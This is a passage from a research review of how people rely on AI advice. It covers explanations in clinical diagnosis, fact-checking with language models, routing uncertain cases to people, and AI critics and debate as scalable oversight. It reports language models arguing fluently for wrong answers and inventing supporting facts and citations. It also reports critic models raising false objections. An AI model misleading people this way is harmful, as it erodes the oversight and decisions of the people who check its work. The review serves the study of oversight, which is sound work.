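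This should in principle make systematic errors easier to catch, but a heatmap covers one case at a time and doesn't show the rule behind the model's scores. Each clinician saw the biased model's output for only three patients. A false rule can also resemble a true one. Old age does make pneumonia more likely, so a high score for an old patient looks reasonable. Unlike random errors, which are spread across patients, systematic errors repeatedly affect the same group. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, gives the example of a model that learns from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, and so rates women as lower risk.

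Developers can look for such rules before anyone uses the model, by comparing its errors across many patients of different ages, sexes and weights. Jabbour recommends this kind of validation. A clinician looking at one patient and one heatmap has much less evidence from which to detect such a rule.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment saw some nonsensical heatmaps and lost trust in all of them. In that experiment, heatmaps added only 1.5 percentage points with the ordinary model. The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most.

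### When the AI misleads a specialist

Later clinical studies have mostly found small average gains from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but that further gain was not significant.

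Averages like these can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included photographs that the AI got wrong and looked at those cases separately. The researchers showed 31 medical geneticists photographs of 18 children and asked which of five genetic syndromes each child had, if any. The geneticists answered first alone and then with an AI's probabilities. Thirteen also saw a heatmap of the face and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the AI.

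When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by 21 percentage points with probabilities alone and by 20.5 points with explanations. The explanations seemed to make people less sure of themselves in these cases, since confidence dropped further in the group that saw them. The groups were so small that only a large benefit to accuracy would have been visible.

Cited evidence, unlike a heatmap, can bring in facts from outside the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested cited evidence with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer to each from a language model that searches textbooks, guidelines and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the model's answer, whether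 or not they thought that answer was right, and could then change their own answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they did depended heavily on how they judged the citations:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: changed to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
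| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians used the evidence, and it was generally useful. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The model's accuracy works out to about 88% on the questions that three physicians rated. If it did equally well on the rest, the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

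### Hiding the AI's wrong answers

If explanations don't help clinicians reject a wrong score, a hospital might try hiding scores that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. They used the known diagnoses to find the AI's wrong scores. One group of clinicians saw these scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. To make the test realistic, the researchers also hid a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

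The table covers only the diseases whose scores the researchers marked for hiding.

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a hidden score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. They may also have thought more about the diseases that still had scores. When the AI withheld its answer, these clinicians decided differently than they would have without it, contrary to the usual assumption in simulations of human-AI teams.

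### How much experience protects

More experienced professionals resist wrong advice better, though far from completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

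| Experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that used a mostly accurate AI and checked only average performance could easily miss the difference between the groups.

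The follow-up study by Jabbour and colleagues had results in the same direction. Seeing wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, because the study was too small for such comparisons.

Experienced people are also more likely to reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists with the rank of professor accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it differed from their own, while senior trainees accepted it in 84%. The professors' final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a disease of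 the gullet, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had given the right answer.

### Tutors judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, made a similar comparison in teaching. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. All participants first studied guidelines which said that good praise is specific and recognises effort, so "good job" would fail. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had set the correct answers, which makes this an emulation task, although participants found it hard.

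Participants judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions. They saw the praise alone, with GPT-4's verdict, or with the verdict and an explanation, which could be written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. The table leaves out the two versions with highlights, which had no significant effect on reliance.

| | Tutors | Online workers |
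|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with the verdict and reasoning | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Overreliance with the verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overreliance with the verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Underreliance with the verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Underreliance with the verdict and reasoning | 15.6% | 11.5% |

Written reasoning made both groups agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. For every 100 cases, the tutors accepted about four more of its right answers and corrected about two fewer of its wrong ones. Their accuracy therefore rose by about two points, but the researchers found that neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on it. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case when they saw only the AI's verdict and over 10 when they also saw an explanation of either kind.

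The tutors were more willing than the online workers to disagree with the AI, but they were no better at judging when to do so. They caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers, and they ended up less accurate overall. When both groups worked alone, the tutors did no better than the online workers. Their training had given them no measurable advantage on this task, so the result doesn't show that expertise is a handicap.

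### Fairness charts in parole decisions

Explanations can also be designed to make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. Half the participants were Black and half were white, and none had a professional role in parole. The researchers adapted real records so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same criminal histories and rate of reoffending.

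Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, against which ethnic group, and which details about the candidate contributed. Both the AI and its bias were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts came from random numbers, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend.

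Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. People agreed with the AI on 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, not a significant difference. For each participant, the researchers also measured the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, and averaged the size of the gaps. These gaps shrank significantly with the charts, and the researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

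However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who treats both groups identically will still do better on one of them by luck, especially over a few cases. If a person is right with probability *p* and judges *n* candidates from each group, the average gap from luck alone is roughly

0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

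| | Alone | With the AI | With the AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates judged from each group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from luck, at 60% accuracy | 28 points | 20 points | 14 points |

In every condition, the gaps the researchers measured are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment ruled this problem out, but based on the arithmetic, the problem appears to explain the whole decline in these two gaps.

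Their other main result has a similar weakness. The average share of parole refusals that were correct, meaning that the candidate reoffended, rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 62.8% when they had the charts. But half of the candidates reoffended and people deciding alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The average can fall below half only because it gives every participant equal weight, so someone who refused parole once, wrongly, counts as 0%. Such extreme scores are much more common over 8 decisions than over 32.

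## Checking facts in text written by language models

Chatbots usually support a factual answer with a few sentences, even if nobody asks for them. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a chatbot might answer no and add that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million. A highlighting method could only mark words in the question, such as "Brazil".

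*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be how the model arrived at it. Such an explanation can tell readers facts they did not know. But it is also an argument for the answer, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

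### When written reasons help and when they mislead

Written reasoning can help a lot when readers have everything they need to check it. Cohen and colleagues tested this with questions from the LSAT. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These rates imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People with explanations were therefore more accurate than the AI alone, but they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

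An LSAT question includes the text it asks about, so readers can check each step of an explanation against that text. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But a claim about the moons of Neptune doesn't include the facts needed to check it, so readers who don't already know those facts can't verify the claim just by reading it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without improving their average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or only the prediction.

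Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw highlighted words and others saw written explanations, including some by ChatGPT. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and people who saw no explanation scored slightly higher than those who saw ChatGPT's. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. This pattern might not hold for a more accurate AI, because suspicion is more useful when half the answers are wrong.

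In a conversation, a model can also reply to people's doubts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for one of two answers. In one experiment, participants never found out the correct answers. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations persuaded people 48% of the time in the fifth, compared with 38% for one that had argued for the right answer each time.

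### Reading the explanation or the passages behind it

A person who wants to check a claim can ask a chatbot or read the relevant sources. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods in a study of 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players.

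One group of 16 people saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs a search program found in Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT, which was given the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

People scored 59% with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Checking a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. Although the average scores with the two kinds of help were similar, the results differed greatly when ChatGPT was wrong.

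| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said they trusted the explanation because it looked convincing, especially if it quoted Wikipedia, or because they knew nothing about the topic. People given both the explanation and the paragraphs did not do significantly better than people given only the explanation, and they took slightly longer than people given only the paragraphs.

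People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge and politician, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but many wrong explanations don't contradict themselves.

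The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. For the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 67.6%, and people who relied on the paragraphs also did much worse.

### Arguments for and against

Si and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for two explanations of each claim, one for why it was true and one for why it was false. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's single verdict would have been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it would have been right. The losses outweighed the gains because ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims. Weighting the two new figures accordingly gives an overall accuracy of about 69%.

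People now had to decide which argument to believe, and ChatGPT could invent support for either. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history by number of wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against the claim, but in its argument for the claim it ranked him third and cited Wikipedia. Readers couldn't tell which ranking was invented without the article. In other cases, ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both explanations, which was a useful clue that it could produce little support for the opposite verdict.

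*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a later experiment with a more favourable result. Participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

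| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers, and no more wrong ones, than people who saw the answer alone. They were also as accurate as the two-sided group, at 60.4%. Each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers,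 so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9% with the two-sided argument, could easily be due to chance.

People's ratings were again a poor guide. They rated the full reasoning least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the one-sided argument most helpful, although a different model had written that argument afterwards.

### Links that few people open

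Even if people do better with sources than with explanations, a chatbot could show both. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its responses sometimes included an explanation, links to three web pages, or both.

| Theta's response | Accuracy where Theta was right | Accuracy where Theta was wrong |
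|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow its right answers more often and its wrong answers less often. People did best with links and no explanation, but they still averaged only about 53%, when guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

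The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, but people opened one only about a quarter of the time when links appeared. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open links.

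Some participants took links as a sign that the answer was reliable even when they did not open them, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". This is risky because language models can cite pages that do not support the answer or do not exist.

People also corrected more of Theta's errors when the explanation contradicted itself (30.3%) than when it didn't (16.7%), though most people gave the wrong answer in both cases. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which works out at about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so some of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

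### Putting the evidence on the screen

People are much more likely to read evidence if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict had two documents beside it that people could open with a click. 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

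All participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither explanation. The three groups relied on the AI's correct verdicts 71% to 76% of the time and its wrong ones 32% to 39% of the time, with no significant difference between groups, so the written explanations did not noticeably increase overreliance.

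The explanations reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Some people also judged the documents by their style. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and several participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so their experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Participants who doubted a verdict could choose "do more research" instead of giving their own answer, which made it easier to reject a wrong verdict than in Kim's study, where participants had to commit to an answer.

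### Routing uncertain cases to people

In these experiments, people worked on every case, including many that the AI would have got right alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the others to people. They call this kind of routing "hybridisation".

The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. An example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which refers to phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

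The researchers trained a version of Gemini to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. Explain what the evidence implies for each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

They ran this checker 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded the runs that broke the required format, leaving an average of about 33 per sentence. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with 73% confidence. Since there were only two verdicts, confidence could not fall below 50%.

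Agreement between the AI's runs was a good guide to its accuracy. The AI was usually right when nearly all the runs agreed, and it became less accurate as they split more evenly. People's accuracy fell more slowly on the same sentences, so people did better than the AI where it was least confident.

Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers who checked them without help were individually right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.) Routing was right on 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

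The researchers sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. There were 280 of these, or 14.6% of the total. The effect of routing follows from a simple formula:

accuracy with routing = *A* + *q*(*h* − *a*)

Here *A* is the AI's accuracy on all cases, *q* is the share of cases that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracies of the people and the AI on those cases. Majority votes were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, and the AI was right on 60.5%. Multiplying this 10.8-point gap by *q*, which is 14.6%, gives a gain of 1.6 points, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

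The formula shows that people can improve on an AI that is better than they are overall if they beat it on the cases they receive. But they can't correct its errors in the cases they don't receive. Only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, so nobody reviewed them. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, routing would have reached only about 93.5% accuracy.

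Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences. They did not test it on new ones, so the gain may be slightly smaller elsewhere. However, a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 62%.

Routing also needs a measure of confidence that reflects real accuracy, which the quiz teams studied by Gor and colleagues did not have.

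### What to show people who check the uncertain cases

The AI could still help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, for example by saving them a web search. But it was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help might also do harm. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting the AI's work and compared each with no help. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

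The table shows how people's accuracy changed compared with the group that had no help. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Search results, evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
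| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full displays with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Displays that showed the AI's reasoning and verdict had the largest effects in both directions. The version without the AI's confidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 86% where the AI was right. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, because the group's overall score of 69.8% implies accuracy of only about 45% where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people with no help.

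People did better with search results and selected evidence, which gave them quotations and links but no reasoning or verdict from the AI. Where the AI was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. Overall, their accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other display improved it significantly.

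The quotations could help because they came from the web and added facts from outside the model, a case the formal argument about explanations does not cover. Selecting them also mattered, since people who saw the raw search results took longer than any other group and did hardly better than people without help.

The advantage over the other displays is less certain. Evidence was significantly better than the two opposing displays and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six. With nine displays to compare, one might also do best partly by luck.

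In the two opposing displays, the AI argued once for each verdict, making a much shorter debate than the exchanges between models in other research. People who saw them scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the group with no help. They did not overrely on the AI, perhaps because they ignored it. The text was twice as long as in any other display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

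Paying people for accuracy did not solve overreliance. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse where the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that a larger bonus reduced overreliance in their maze tasks. People can always trace a path through a maze if they try harder, but trying harder may not tell them whether an obscure claim is true.

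### When a wrong verdict rests on sound evidence

Jain and colleagues found that evidence did no harm where the AI was wrong, but they note an important caveat. They counted the AI as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but the quotations it had found might still have been true and relevant.

Suppose an AI is checking the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It finds one page saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, but then calls the claim inaccurate. Readers who see only the two quotations will probably conclude that the claim is accurate, but they may be misled if they also see the AI's verdict.

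In a case like this, hiding the verdict removes the AI's mistake and leaves its useful work. The experiment gives a good reason to hide verdicts on uncertain cases, but it does not show that people can resist misleading evidence. To test that, researchers would have to judge the quality of the evidence separately from the verdict and look at the cases where the quotations pointed to the wrong answer.

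Such cases would probably be harder. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, although they had also seen the AI's answer.

### Raters who have had practice

Jain and colleagues needed more judgements per sentence to combine routing with evidence, so they ran the evidence display again with 264 people. Majority votes were now right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when these sentences were routed to people without help, and 91.3% when they were routed to people with evidence.

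This is clear complementary performance, but the evidence may not account for all of the last two points. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many had already practised the task. The 89.3% came from the first wave, when participants had less experience.

A later wave shows how much practice might matter. Workers from the same pool, again without help, scored 82.7% as individuals on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%. The workers who saw the evidence, and whose combined votes produced the 91.3% result, scored 75.1% as individuals on those same sentences. Practice alone could therefore explain most of the improvement in the group that saw the evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have contributed.

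These practised workers no longer benefited significantly from evidence. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, significantly lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the second wave, the same display had neither helped nor harmed people overall. One likely reason is that better raters get more answers right on their own, so there are more cases where a wrong AI verdict can mislead them.

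Routing still worked, scoring 90.3% with majority votes from practised people who had no help. It scored 90.5% when they saw the evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full display.

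## Critiques and debates as aids to finding flaws

An explanation that supports a wrong answer can make the error harder to see. Some researchers have therefore asked AI to critique answers instead. A person can then check a specific objection, which is usually easier than searching the whole answer for a mistake. For example, a programmer who missed a bug can often confirm it quickly once someone points to the line.

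A good critique raises the correction rate, but a model asked to find flaws may also report some that don't exist, which could increase underreliance.

Most of this work comes from AI safety research. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so if the raters miss a flaw, training may reward it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge.

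### Training a model to criticise summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques by imitating human ones. The critiques were of summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king called Steve, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game, Minecraft.

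In the main experiment, paid workers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

People found about 50% more flaws with this help, though most of the extra ones were minor. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Workers found these flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

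The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it, but workers with help made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

The experiment had no condition with the model's critiques alone, so it shows that the critiques helped people but not whether people with critiques did better than the model alone. In a separate comparison, people rated the model's critiques much less helpful than human ones. A model that writes weak critiques can evidently still help people who are free to ignore the bad ones.

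Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect that a summary was flawed with their ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models. A model that detects a flaw but cannot describe it can only give a general warning, which leaves the person with nothing specific to check.

### Critiques of computer code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that criticises computer code. The training worked like this:

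1. A programmer inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, and described it as if they had found it in a review.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The programmer ranked the critiques, knowing which bug they ought to mention.
4. Another model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

Planting the bugs gave the programmers known flaws to judge the critiques against. With ordinary code, they might not have known whether a critique had missed a serious problem.

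The researchers then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of programmers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some programmers started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Other programmers rated the reviews without knowing who had written them.

| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and quibbles | Preferred to a programmer's own review |
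|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| Programmer with CriticGPT | Higher | In between | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the pair | Most | 62.8% |

The preference rates are for code with bugs that occurred naturally. On the planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the programmers did alone.

Programmers working with CriticGPT did not find more flaws than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and they helped mainly by removing false criticisms. At the same coverage of serious problems, the pair raised fewer invented problems and quibbles than CriticGPT could alone. Whether this counts as complementary performance depends on how much harm a false criticism does.

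### The cost of false criticisms

One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this security flaw. It also flagged that the code opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. A programmer can dismiss that criticism at once, but an invented bug can sound as technical as a real one and take a long time to rule out.

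A critic that raises more points is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. They generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *b* × number of passages criticised

A larger *b* favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which value would help human raters most.

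The best balance between catching flaws and raising false objections depends on how often the code is wrong. Suppose a critic raises a serious objection to 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. About 82% of its objections are justified if half of the programs are faulty, but only about 19% are if one program in 20 is faulty. As models write better code, a critic has to object to a smaller share of sound programs to stay useful.

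CriticGPT's main tests used only code with known bugs, so they cannot show how often it would lead people to reject correct code. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing this with ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers.

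The researchers also tried a task where they could measure accuracy directly. Programmers had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not help significantly, apparently because the model could not find the bugs either.

In a later account of its code-review tools, OpenAI says CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can search a whole project and run the code. With this access, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. Running the code gives the reader evidence that does not depend on how convincing the critique sounds.

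### Debate before a judge

A person who cannot tell whether a critique is right might want a second critic to challenge it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, training AI systems to win debates would also train them to be truthful.

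To test debate with people, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Many have used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees little or none of it. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries about displeasing its masters, so the quotation could not settle the question. The side defending the right answer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but if the story did mention them, the opponent could have quoted the passage. The opponent's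 failure to do so is a clue that a judge would not get from one side alone.

The example comes from the materials of two experiments that found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each answer. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Two later research groups found that debate helped.

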